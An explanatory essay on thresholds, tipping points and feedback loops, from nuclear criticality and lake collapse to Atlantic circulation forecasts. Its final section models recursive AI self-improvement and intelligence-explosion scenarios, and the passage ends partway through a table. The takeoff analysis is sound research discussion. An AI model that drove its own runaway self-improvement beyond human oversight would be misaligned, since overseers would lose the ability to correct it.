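# Threshold effects and regime change in arguments about technological risk

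## What counts as a threshold or a regime change?

A threshold is a value of some quantity beyond which a system's behaviour changes in kind or its rate of change shifts markedly. Water on a stove warms steadily and then, at about 100 °C, boils. A regime is a period or condition in which a system keeps to one pattern of behaviour, and a regime change is a move from one pattern to another. The phrase has no political meaning here.

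Arguments about dangerous technology often rely on both ideas. People who worry about a technology often grant that its progress has been gradual and that society has coped so far, but argue that this will stop being true at some point, after which events will follow different rules. Climate scientists reason this way about ice sheets and ocean currents, and writers have long reasoned the same way about machines that could design better machines. Their critics reply that progress will stay about as manageable as it has been, or that the supposed threshold is only rapid, continuous change.

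"Threshold" can mean at least four things: a tipping point between two stable states, a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself, a break in a measured trend, or a limit set by a rule. Evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### Four meanings of one word

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedback carries it to a different state. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a person leaning back in a chair, which has two stable states, upright and fallen. The chair returns upright after a small lean but falls if the person leans past the balance point, where a nudge either way decides the outcome. Once it has fallen, reversing the last inch of lean does not bring it back up. This is called hysteresis, meaning that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change at the same point.

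*What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) describes the Veluwemeer, a shallow Dutch lake that stayed clear for years while nutrients built up in it. Eventually the water grew cloudy enough to shade out the plants on the bottom. Losing plants made the water even cloudier, and in the late 1960s this feedback pushed the lake into a murky state from which recovery was very difficult.

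Scientists disagree about how strictly to use the term "tipping point". The oldest use that van Nes and colleagues found was in studies of white residents leaving American city neighbourhoods in the 1950s. They favour a loose definition that covers any case where self-reinforcing feedback speeds up a change and drives the system to a new state. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, also require the change to persist, so that the system does not return by itself when the pressure eases. The stricter definition is more helpful in arguments about risk, because persistence separates a disaster from a mistake that somebody can correct.

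A microphone placed too near its own loudspeaker can create a self-sustaining loop. The microphone picks up sound, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again. Above a certain volume setting, this produces a squeal. The reproduction number is how many further units one unit of change produces in the next cycle. The effect grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Turning the volume back down stops the squeal, so a loop's reproduction number can pass 1 without any hysteresis.

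A structural break is a date at which the parameters of a measured trend, such as its growth rate, change. Suppose a savings account pays 2% a year and the bank raises the rate to 4%. The balance now doubles in about 18 years instead of 35, though it does not jump on the day of the change. No feedback loop has passed a critical point, and the bank could lower the rate again tomorrow. Somebody looking only at the balance would need several statements from after the change to be sure it had happened, and even then could not tell why. A break in a trend can be caused by a feedback loop passing a critical point, or equally by somebody spending more money.

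Some thresholds are lines that people draw. A driver's reflexes worsen gradually with each drink, and nothing special happens in the body at the legal alcohol limit. The legislature chose that number, and crossing it changes the penalty. A capability threshold in AI is a similar line, a level of ability that a company or regulator names in advance as requiring extra safeguards. When a company announces that a model has reached one, we learn about the model and what the company has promised to do, but it does not follow that the way AI progresses has changed.

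### The reproduction number, cycle by cycle

The arithmetic is short. If each cycle multiplies the effect by k, then after n cycles a starting effect N₀ has become N₀ × kⁿ. Starting from 100 units:

| Reproduction number k | After 1 cycle | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 105 | 110 | 122 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 161 | 259 | 673 |

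At 0.9, 12% of the starting effect is left after 20 cycles. At 1.1, the effect has grown nearly sevenfold. The middle rows show that the threshold at 1 is sharp in the long run but hard to detect in the short run. The effect eventually dies out in a loop at 0.99 and keeps growing in a loop at 1.01, but after one cycle the two differ by only 2% of the starting effect, which an observer with noisy instruments could easily miss.

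Growth above 1 does not last forever. Lenton and colleagues give the example of an infection that each carrier passes to four others. It spreads by itself until most of the population has caught it, and then it runs out of people to infect.

Nuclear fission is the standard physical case. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, and each may split another nucleus, leak away, or be absorbed without causing fission. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text, defines k for a reactor as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost in the generation before. A reactor is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k is exactly 1, and supercritical when k is above 1. In the text's worked example, 1,000 neutrons at k = 1.002 become 1,105 after 50 generations.

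Enrico Fermi's team first raised a reactor's neutron multiplication factor above 1 on December 2, 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a pile of graphite bricks and uranium, with cadmium rods inserted to absorb neutrons. *The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) is based on the recollections of people who were there. By its account, George Weil drew the last rod out in steps, and after each step the neutron counters clicked faster and then levelled off at rates Fermi had calculated beforehand.

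The neutron count levelled off because each cycle kept only a fraction k of the old neutrons, while the uranium spontaneously emitted a small number of new ones, S. Under these conditions the total settles at S/(1 − k), which is ten times S when k is 0.9, a hundred times S at 0.99 and a thousand times S at 0.999. The count therefore rose much higher as the pile neared the threshold but still settled after every step, and someone who knew the formula could use the counter readings to work out how far the pile was from the threshold.

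At 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled the rod out another foot. Allardice and Trapnell report that Fermi told a colleague the trace would now "climb and continue to climb", and it did. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* puts k at 1.0006 and the power at about half a watt, barely enough for a small light bulb. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. Fermi then ordered a rod back in, and the reaction stopped.

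Nothing about an individual neutron changed when k passed 1, so a very small difference in the arrangement separated a reaction that levels off from one that does not. The reproduction number determined whether the reaction grew, but its speed also depended on the length of a cycle. At k = 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,155 cycles, and the doubling took two minutes, so each cycle lasted roughly a tenth of a second. Growth was this slow because a small share of fission neutrons come out late, and the pile needed them to stay above 1. The reaction grows enormously faster in an assembly that exceeds 1 on its prompt neutrons alone, as a nuclear weapon does.

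The crossing was also reversible, at least at half a watt with a man standing by the rope. That morning, an automatic safety rod had slammed into the pile and stopped the test before the pile reached the physical threshold, because somebody had set the rod's trigger level too low. That trigger level was a different kind of threshold, one set by people.

### Why an exponential has no knee

A quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period is growing exponentially. On ordinary axes, its curve looks flat for a long time and then seems to bend sharply upward. The bend (the "knee") is an artefact of the drawing, though people often mistake it for a threshold.

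A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 in year 10. On a chart that ends there, the curve looks flat until about year 7 and steep afterwards. On a chart that ends at year 20, when the quantity passes a million, the bend appears at about year 17, and the year 10 value is a thousandth of the way up the page, indistinguishable from zero. Because 2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t, moving ten years along the curve has exactly the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. The position of the bend therefore depends on the chart's scale, and no point on the curve is special in itself.

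The inventor Ray Kurzweil charted accelerating technology and forecast a "singularity", a point beyond which the future becomes unimaginable, for around 2040. Kevin Kelly replied in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that an exponential looks nearly vertical at whatever date the chart stops. In Kelly's example, Benjamin Franklin, plotting the same data in 1800, would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen then. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains that the mathematical term does not fit, because it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity, and an exponential never does that at any finite date.

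Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, not a point of infinity. The clarification is fair, but it turns a claim about growth into a claim about foresight, which the steepness of a curve does not support.

A better objection to Kelly came twenty years later, when a reader pointed out that water freezing or a metal becoming magnetic has nothing to do with the *rate* at which anything changes. The temperature falls smoothly, and the order of the system changes anyway. Kelly agreed, and added that such a transition in AI could come "any day now". The two points are compatible, because a smooth exponential contains no threshold but can still push something else across one. In the reactor, the quantity to watch was k, and the height of the neutron trace mattered mainly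 as evidence of k.

This affects how to read the two most common measures of AI progress. The time horizon, calculated by the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Both track frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A steady trend in either measure doesn't show whether a threshold is just ahead. A sudden steepening would be a structural break, but researchers would still have to find its cause.

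### The argument in premises

Writers on climate, ecology and AI tend to argue from thresholds in much the same form:

1. A threshold exists.
2. Nobody knows where it is.
3. Crossing it is hard to reverse.
4. There will be little warning.
5. So it is better to act early, before the danger is plain.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a clear statement of the threshold argument for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares use fission to explain threshold effects and then turn to brains. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains, with much the same parts, and they grew by small steps. Somewhere along the way, the difference between humans and chimpanzees became enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AI might have a threshold of its own in recursive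 self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, with or without humans in the process. Models and measurements are needed to determine whether that loop has a reproduction number above 1.

Each premise needs its own evidence. The comparison with chimpanzees supports the existence of a threshold by showing that small changes in a brain *can* have very large effects. But it is only one case, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language or science, which may have made the difference for humans, need not act as a threshold for AIs that had some of both from the start. Fermi had much stronger evidence, because his theory implied a threshold at exactly 1 and the project built thirty smaller piles to measure how far away that threshold was.

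It is easy to believe that nobody knows where the threshold for AI lies. People who cannot say what the threshold consists of cannot rule out that it is close, that it is decades away, or that it does not exist.

How easily a change can be reversed depends on the kind of threshold. The fallen chair and the murky lake don't easily return to their earlier state, but the squealing microphone and the Chicago pile do. Showing that a feedback loop's gain can exceed 1 therefore doesn't show that the resulting change is permanent.

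A change can come with little warning even when the underlying process has no threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares mention bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, and a few hours later it covers the dish. Its growth is exponential throughout, and the only threshold in the example is the limit of human eyesight. Conversely, some real tipping points are preceded by warning signs, for reasons that come from the mathematics of tipping.

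Arguing from a threshold to early action requires judgments about values and downsides. Abrams and colleagues likewise argue that poorly mapped thresholds in ecosystems and climate strengthen the case for precaution. Their inference depends heavily on the changes being irreversible, as they acknowledge, and they recommend monitoring and adjusting when people can undo the changes. It also assumes that some early action would work and that its downsides would be acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster from superintelligent AI whether it arrives quickly or slowly, so thresholds matter only to the timing in their argument. Disproving every threshold would weaken their case for urgency but not their main claim.

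The two main camps in these arguments are accelerationist and precautionary. Accelerationists hold that faster technological progress is, on balance, better or safer. People with precautionary views hold that serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proven the harm. An accelerationist can accept that AI has a threshold and still want to reach it sooner, and someone with precautionary views can doubt that any threshold exists and still want to slow down.

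## How can a gradual cause produce an abrupt change?

The Veluwemeer took in nutrients for years before it turned murky. One short equation reproduces that pattern:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

The variable x is the state of the system. For a lake, it could measure murkiness, with negative values for clear water and positive values for murky water. The variable r is the outside pressure, here the nutrient load. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which x changes, so x rises when the right-hand side is positive, falls when it is negative and stays constant when it is zero. The lone x on the right is the feedback, which makes a murky lake murkier and a clear lake clearer. The last term, −x³, is tiny when x is near zero but outweighs the feedback when x is far from zero, which keeps x within bounds.

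### The fold

With r at 0, the equation has resting states at −1, 0 and 1, but only the outer two are stable. A nudge from −1 to −0.9 makes the right-hand side −0.17, so the clear lake returns to −1. If x is nudged from 0 to 0.1, the right-hand side becomes +0.10 and x moves further away. The resting state at 0 marks the border between clear and murky, like the balance point of the leaning chair.

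Suppose r now rises slowly. The clear state climbs from −1, and the border falls toward it. Resting states satisfy r = x³ − x, and this curve turns around where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero, which happens at x = ±0.577, where r = ∓0.385. Mathematicians call each turning point a fold. At r = 0.385 the clear state and the border merge at x = −0.577 and vanish, and the only remaining resting state is far away, at x = 1.15.

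The table follows the state as r rises from −0.5 to 0.5 (middle column, reading down) and then falls again (right-hand column, reading up).

| Pressure r | State while r rises | State while r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Raising r from −0.5 to 0.3 moves the state by only 0.4, but raising it slightly further, past 0.385, moves the state by almost 2. Lowering r back to 0.3, or even to 0, doesn't restore the clear lake, because the murky state is also stable at those values. This effect, called hysteresis, means that the lake clears only when r drops below −0.385, which in this equation is 0.77 below the point of collapse.

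The jump is abrupt relative to the change in r, but it still takes time. If r goes from 0 straight to 0.40, just past the fold, x takes about 19 time units to get from −1 to 1, and it spends most of that time moving slowly past the point where the clear state used to be. If r returns to 0 after five units, x falls back to −1, so a short overshoot of a tipping point can be harmless.

An abrupt change can also occur without a fold. Without the feedback term, the equation is dx/dt = r − x³, with a resting state at the cube root of r. As r rises from −0.1 to 0.1, that state moves from −0.46 to 0.46, which would look dramatic on a chart, but it retraces the same path when r falls. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes sensitive systems of this sort from those with a fold.

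### Slow pressure, noise and speed

In a fold bifurcation, a parameter changes slowly until the stable state the system was in no longer exists. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from tipping caused by noise and tipping caused by how fast a parameter changes, and shows that each can happen without the others.

Noise means random shocks. In the fold equation, at r = 0, a shock must move the clear lake by more than 1 to carry it over the border. At r = 0.3 a shock of 0.45 is enough, and at r = 0.38 a shock of 0.11 is enough. A noisy system will therefore often tip before its parameter reaches the fold, and it can tip even if the parameter never moves. Ashwin and colleagues cite a simple climate model in which random weather flips the planet between warm and cold states about once in 100,000 years.

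Tipping caused by speed is less intuitive. Their simplest example is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where μ is a fixed positive number and λ is an outside condition that rises steadily. The letter r now stands for the speed at which λ rises. If λ stays still, at any value whatever, the system has a stable resting state at x = −λ − √μ, so no level of λ is dangerous in itself. When λ rises, this resting state moves down, and x has to follow it.

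To see whether x can follow, let y = x + λ, which grows as x falls behind. Because λ rises at speed r,

dy/dt = dx/dt + r = y² − μ + r

A resting state for y requires y² = μ − r, which has a real solution only if r does not exceed μ. If r is below μ, x trails its moving target at a constant distance, but if r is above μ, dy/dt is positive everywhere and y grows without limit.

If μ = 1 and the system starts at rest, raising λ at a speed of 1.1 makes it collapse after about 9 time units, when λ has risen by about 10. At a speed of 0.9, the same rise takes 11 time units and the system does not collapse. The critical speed is lower for a system that is already out of balance. In this example, starting at y = 0.5 lowers it from 1 to 0.75.

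Ashwin and colleagues also produced speed-induced tipping in the simple climate model, which has an ocean and a feedback from reflective ice. In two runs, they shifted the strength of the ice feedback between the same start and end values at different rates. At a rate setting of 0.18 per year, the temperature wobbled and returned to its resting state. At 0.19, it kept moving away from that state.

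This result is the most useful one here for arguments about pace. Someone who claims that institutions can absorb a technology over thirty years but not over five has to say what must adapt and how quickly it can, but doesn't have to name a critical level of the technology.

However, slower change can be more dangerous. Ashwin and colleagues sketch a system that tips when a parameter moves slowly through a dangerous range but survives when the parameter crosses it quickly, for the same reason that the lake survives a short overshoot. In another sketch, slow and fast changes both cause tipping, and only intermediate speeds are safe. Which case applies depends on whether the danger comes from a range of conditions or from the rate of change.

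### Crowds and conventions

People can supply the feedback too. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each member of a crowd a threshold: the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

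If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one rioter. The first person breaks a window, and nobody joins because nobody has a threshold of 1. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

The altered crowd can settle at either one rioter or 100. If a passer-by throws a second stone, the two people with threshold 2 join, and the rest follow. A survey of opinions in the square would not have revealed this, because the outcome depends on a gap in the distribution of thresholds, and surveys usually report averages.

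The example is contrived, but Granovetter found a similar jump in a more natural one. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with a mean of 25, then increased the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

Real people don't follow exact thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran the bell-curve crowd at its critical point. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of their simulated crowds rioted almost to the last person and the others fizzled. When people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, turnout converged on 100% within 25 steps, because someone who joined by mistake could trigger the next person just as the missing person would have. Groups of ten produced too few mistakes to fill the gaps,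 so the outcome stayed hard to predict. One missing agitator is therefore a poor explanation for why a large crowd stayed calm, but the corrected model still produces abrupt tipping.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory test, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and simultaneously typed a name for it. Both people earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing. Every group soon settled on one name.

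The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name. In five groups the confederates made up 21% of the total or less, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name. In the other five, where the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the ordinary members switched. In one matched pair of groups, the new name caught on only in the group with one extra confederate.

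Ten groups is a small sample, but the gap between the two outcomes is wide, and the model Centola and colleagues built beforehand predicted a tipping point close to the one they found. They note that the 25% figure doesn't transfer to other settings. It depends on how many past rounds people take into account, and earlier theories and case studies had suggested anything from 10% to 40%. The participants also had only a financial reason to keep the old name, whereas people often care about their customs.

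Each minority stayed at a fixed size, so the experiment didn't test whether the new name would last after the confederates left. It probably would have, because by then everyone earned more by sticking to it. The same incentive to use what others already use can lock in one of two competing technologies.

### Warning signs before a fold

A system approaching a fold does give some warning. As the resting state and the border approach each other, the force that pulls the system back after a disturbance weakens, and at the fold it reaches zero. In the lake equation the rate of recovery is 3x² − 1, which gives these values for small disturbances:

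| Pressure r | Clear state | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance, relative to r = 0 | Autocorrelation over one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Variance rises because new shocks arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. Autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next, rises because a system that recovers slowly stays near where it was. Both can change a lot while the average state barely moves. Scheffer and colleagues explain that this slowing down occurs before any fold, whatever the system is made of, so an observer could in principle detect it without understanding the mechanism.

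Early warning signals have been detected before a regime shift at least once in a whole ecosystem. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. However, the researchers knew which lake they were destabilising and in which direction.

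These signals have limits that follow from the models. Ashwin and colleagues note that tipping caused by noise needs no loss of stability, so there is no reason to expect a warning. Some kinds of speed-induced tipping may also escape detection. A slowdown can precede a steep but reversible change, so finding one doesn't show that the system has a second stable state. Measuring variance and autocorrelation also takes a long record. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

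### The Atlantic forecast

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, grows dense and sinks. Fresh meltwater makes the surface water lighter and weakens the sinking. A weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which makes the water there lighter still. This feedback makes the circulation a natural candidate for a fold.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) tried to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in a region of the North Atlantic as a proxy, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. Variance and autocorrelation, measured over 50-year windows, rose above their natural range around 1970 and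 stayed there. They then fitted a fold equation whose hidden parameter moves linearly towards its critical value. In the preprint, the most likely date was 2057, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128.

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the temperature record is a poor stand-in, that the parameter won't keep changing linearly, or that the system has no fold. The Ditlevsens say that 150 years of data only marginally meet the conditions for early warning.

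One objection is that the statistical warning signals may be unreliable. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and applied the usual statistics to it. The results depended on which period before the collapse they analysed. If the method is unreliable in a simulation where the collapse is certain, it is hard to trust a date it gives for the real ocean. They proposed a physical indicator instead, the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. From this they concluded that the circulation is on its way to tipping, though they gave no year.

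Other researchers doubt that the circulation would collapse. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, examined 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse warming and extreme inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and that water has to sink again somewhere. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, warmed a model by up to 10 °C and then cooled it. The circulation fell below the level they had defined as a collapse, but it weakened roughly in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly as the model cooled. This suggests that it crossed their chosen level without passing a fold.

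Some evidence suggests that these models are too stable, so their results may not settle the matter. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports a loss of stability in the eastern part of the subpolar North Atlantic, both in observations and in models. The models match the observed loss only when their warming exceeds the Paris Agreement's goal, so the real circulation could reach a tipping point much earlier than they indicate. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, both simple and complex models can produce an abrupt, irreversible weakening if researchers add enough fresh water. It also notes that the circulation did not collapse abruptly this century in any of the models in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but that the panel lowered its confidence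 in that finding.

Researchers have more recently looked for physical precursors. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) ran a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show that the real current has trended northward since 1993, but without such a jump. This gradual drift is consistent with a weakening circulation, which nearly everyone expects, but it is much weaker evidence of a fold.

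The date is thus the weakest part of the 2023 forecast. The evidence that the circulation is losing stability is better, since it comes from more than one method. Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary warming can push the circulation into a second state that persists, despite decades of work on a system with known physics and 150 years of temperature records.

### What a tipping claim must supply

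Anyone who says a system is near a tipping point should be able to name the state variable, the quantity that will jump. In Centola's experiment it is the share of people using the new name, and in the Atlantic it is the strength of the flow. "Society" and "the climate" are too vague, because nobody could measure whether they had tipped.

The claim also needs a feedback, described in enough detail for someone to check whether it is strong enough to produce a fold. Every fold depends on a feedback, and removing the feedback term from the lake equation removes the fold.

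Evidence of a second stable state is the hardest to get. It can come from history, if the system has been in that state before, or from an experiment or a well-tested model in which the change persists after the pressure eases. Rising variance is not sufficient evidence. Without better evidence, the change may still be real and harmful, but there is no reason to think it permanent. Claims about AI's effects on society need the same evidence. AI that improves AI may be different, because a quantity that keeps growing has not settled into a second state.

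## When would AI that improves AI become self-sustaining?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

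That conclusion needs another premise, because a machine can keep designing better successors while the total improvement stays small. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, working on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster, and the faster version finds a few more improvements in the time it has. The second pass brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, but the total never passes 25%. Every version is faster than the one before, as Good's argument requires, but each new gain is a fifth of the last. The compiler has a reproduction number of 0.2, and its total gain levels off for the same reason that the neutron count in Fermi's pile did when k was below 1.

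Good's argument lacks a premise about diminishing returns. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so a better machine also faces a harder problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee one, because AI systems doing the research can run short of good ideas, as human researchers can.

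### One equation, three futures

Economists often describe a feedback loop like this one with a short equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A is the AI's ability, k sets the overall speed, and r determines how strongly present ability affects the pace of improvement. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, kAʳ⁻¹. If r is 1, this rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, and if r is above 1, the rate increases.

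The table starts each case at A = 1. Time is in units of kt, so that the value of k doesn't matter.

| kt | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

By kt = 4, the growth rate has fallen to a little over half its starting value in the left-hand case and risen to five times its starting value in the right-hand case. At kt = 5, ability in the right-hand case becomes infinite. Some authors use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

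In the first row, at kt = 1, the values for r = 0.8 and r = 1 differ by less than 10%, which is well within the error of most measurements of AI capability. Someone watching only the level of A would find it hard to tell which outcome was coming until it had largely happened.

People can take the equation seriously without believing in the infinity it predicts. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes in it. A curve with r above 1 can fit well for a while and then fail when some limit takes effect, just as exponential growth describes only the early part of an epidemic.

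### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent r depends on two quantities that economists have tried to measure for decades. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of research in which

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the level of technology quadruples, the same team achieves half the percentage growth.

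With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas are getting harder to find, so growth slows. Historically, research has kept its pace because the number of researchers grew.

AI changes the model if it can do the research itself. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With computing power C, the research workforce is L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

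dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so r exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Growth accelerates if the extra AI researchers that each improvement makes possible more than compensate for ideas getting harder to find. When λ and β are both 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency provides four times as many researchers. Together they work twice as fast, but the problems are twice as hard, so the growth rate stays the same.

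Ord notes that the model describes a growing workforce of equally clever AIs, not an explosion in intelligence itself, which nobody has modelled well. He treats the result as a rough lower bound, because AIs could also spend some of their effort on making cleverer successors. The value of λ for AIs is uncertain too. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the returns from adding parallel agents diminish much faster than most such models assume.

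### Two quantities called r

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses r differently, to mean the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. In Jones's terms this is the ratio λ/β. Both versions of r pass 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 while the ratio is 2. Using an estimate of the ratio as the exponent therefore gives badly wrong growth curves.

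Tom Davidson illustrated the ratio in a talk at the AI company Anthropic in September 2023. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after three papers it has doubled its own efficiency, so that two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish it in two months. If every later doubling also takes a third more papers than the one before, the doublings take 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 months, and so on, adding up to no more than nine months. Davidson calls this case "foom". If the second doubling takes eight papers instead, the two copies need four months and progress slows down, which he calls "fizzle". Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the last.

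Davidson's evidence in 2023 came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Each doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the previous one, which put the result just on the "foom" side. He called the data very noisy and warned that the result might not apply to more general AI.

Eth and Davidson later also concluded that the ratio could be above 1, which is high enough to overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. They also found serious problems in the data on research effort and its results.

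These estimates are less independent than they may look. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on one set of figures from 2024, and so did a follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Together, the estimates make a ratio above 1 hard to dismiss, but they don't show that the ratio is above 1 for today's language models. They also apply to a world in which AI already does the research, and provide little evidence about how close that world is.

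### Infinite growth needs vanishing cycles

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but real AI development comes in steps. Humans or AIs have to design, train, test and deploy each system before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and his main result is that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

If every cycle takes a year, only ten cycles fit into ten years. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, however large the steps are. Even if the AI's ability were squared at every cycle, it would grow very fast but never become infinite. To reach infinity in a finite time, the AI would have to go through infinitely many cycles in that time, which requires the length of the cycles to shrink towards zero.

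The cycles also have to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Cycles of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continuing in that pattern, add up to exactly one year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also become as short as you like, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many can't fit before any date. If the cycles do shrink quickly enough, the size of the gain per cycle hardly matters. Adding the same small amount each time makes the total infinite, provided it has no upper limit.

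The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs take over the research behind this. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that half a year. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years, at which point the speed is infinite.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than three months, because a factory has to build the new chips. The first four doublings go as before, and each later doubling takes three months.

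| Years elapsed | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
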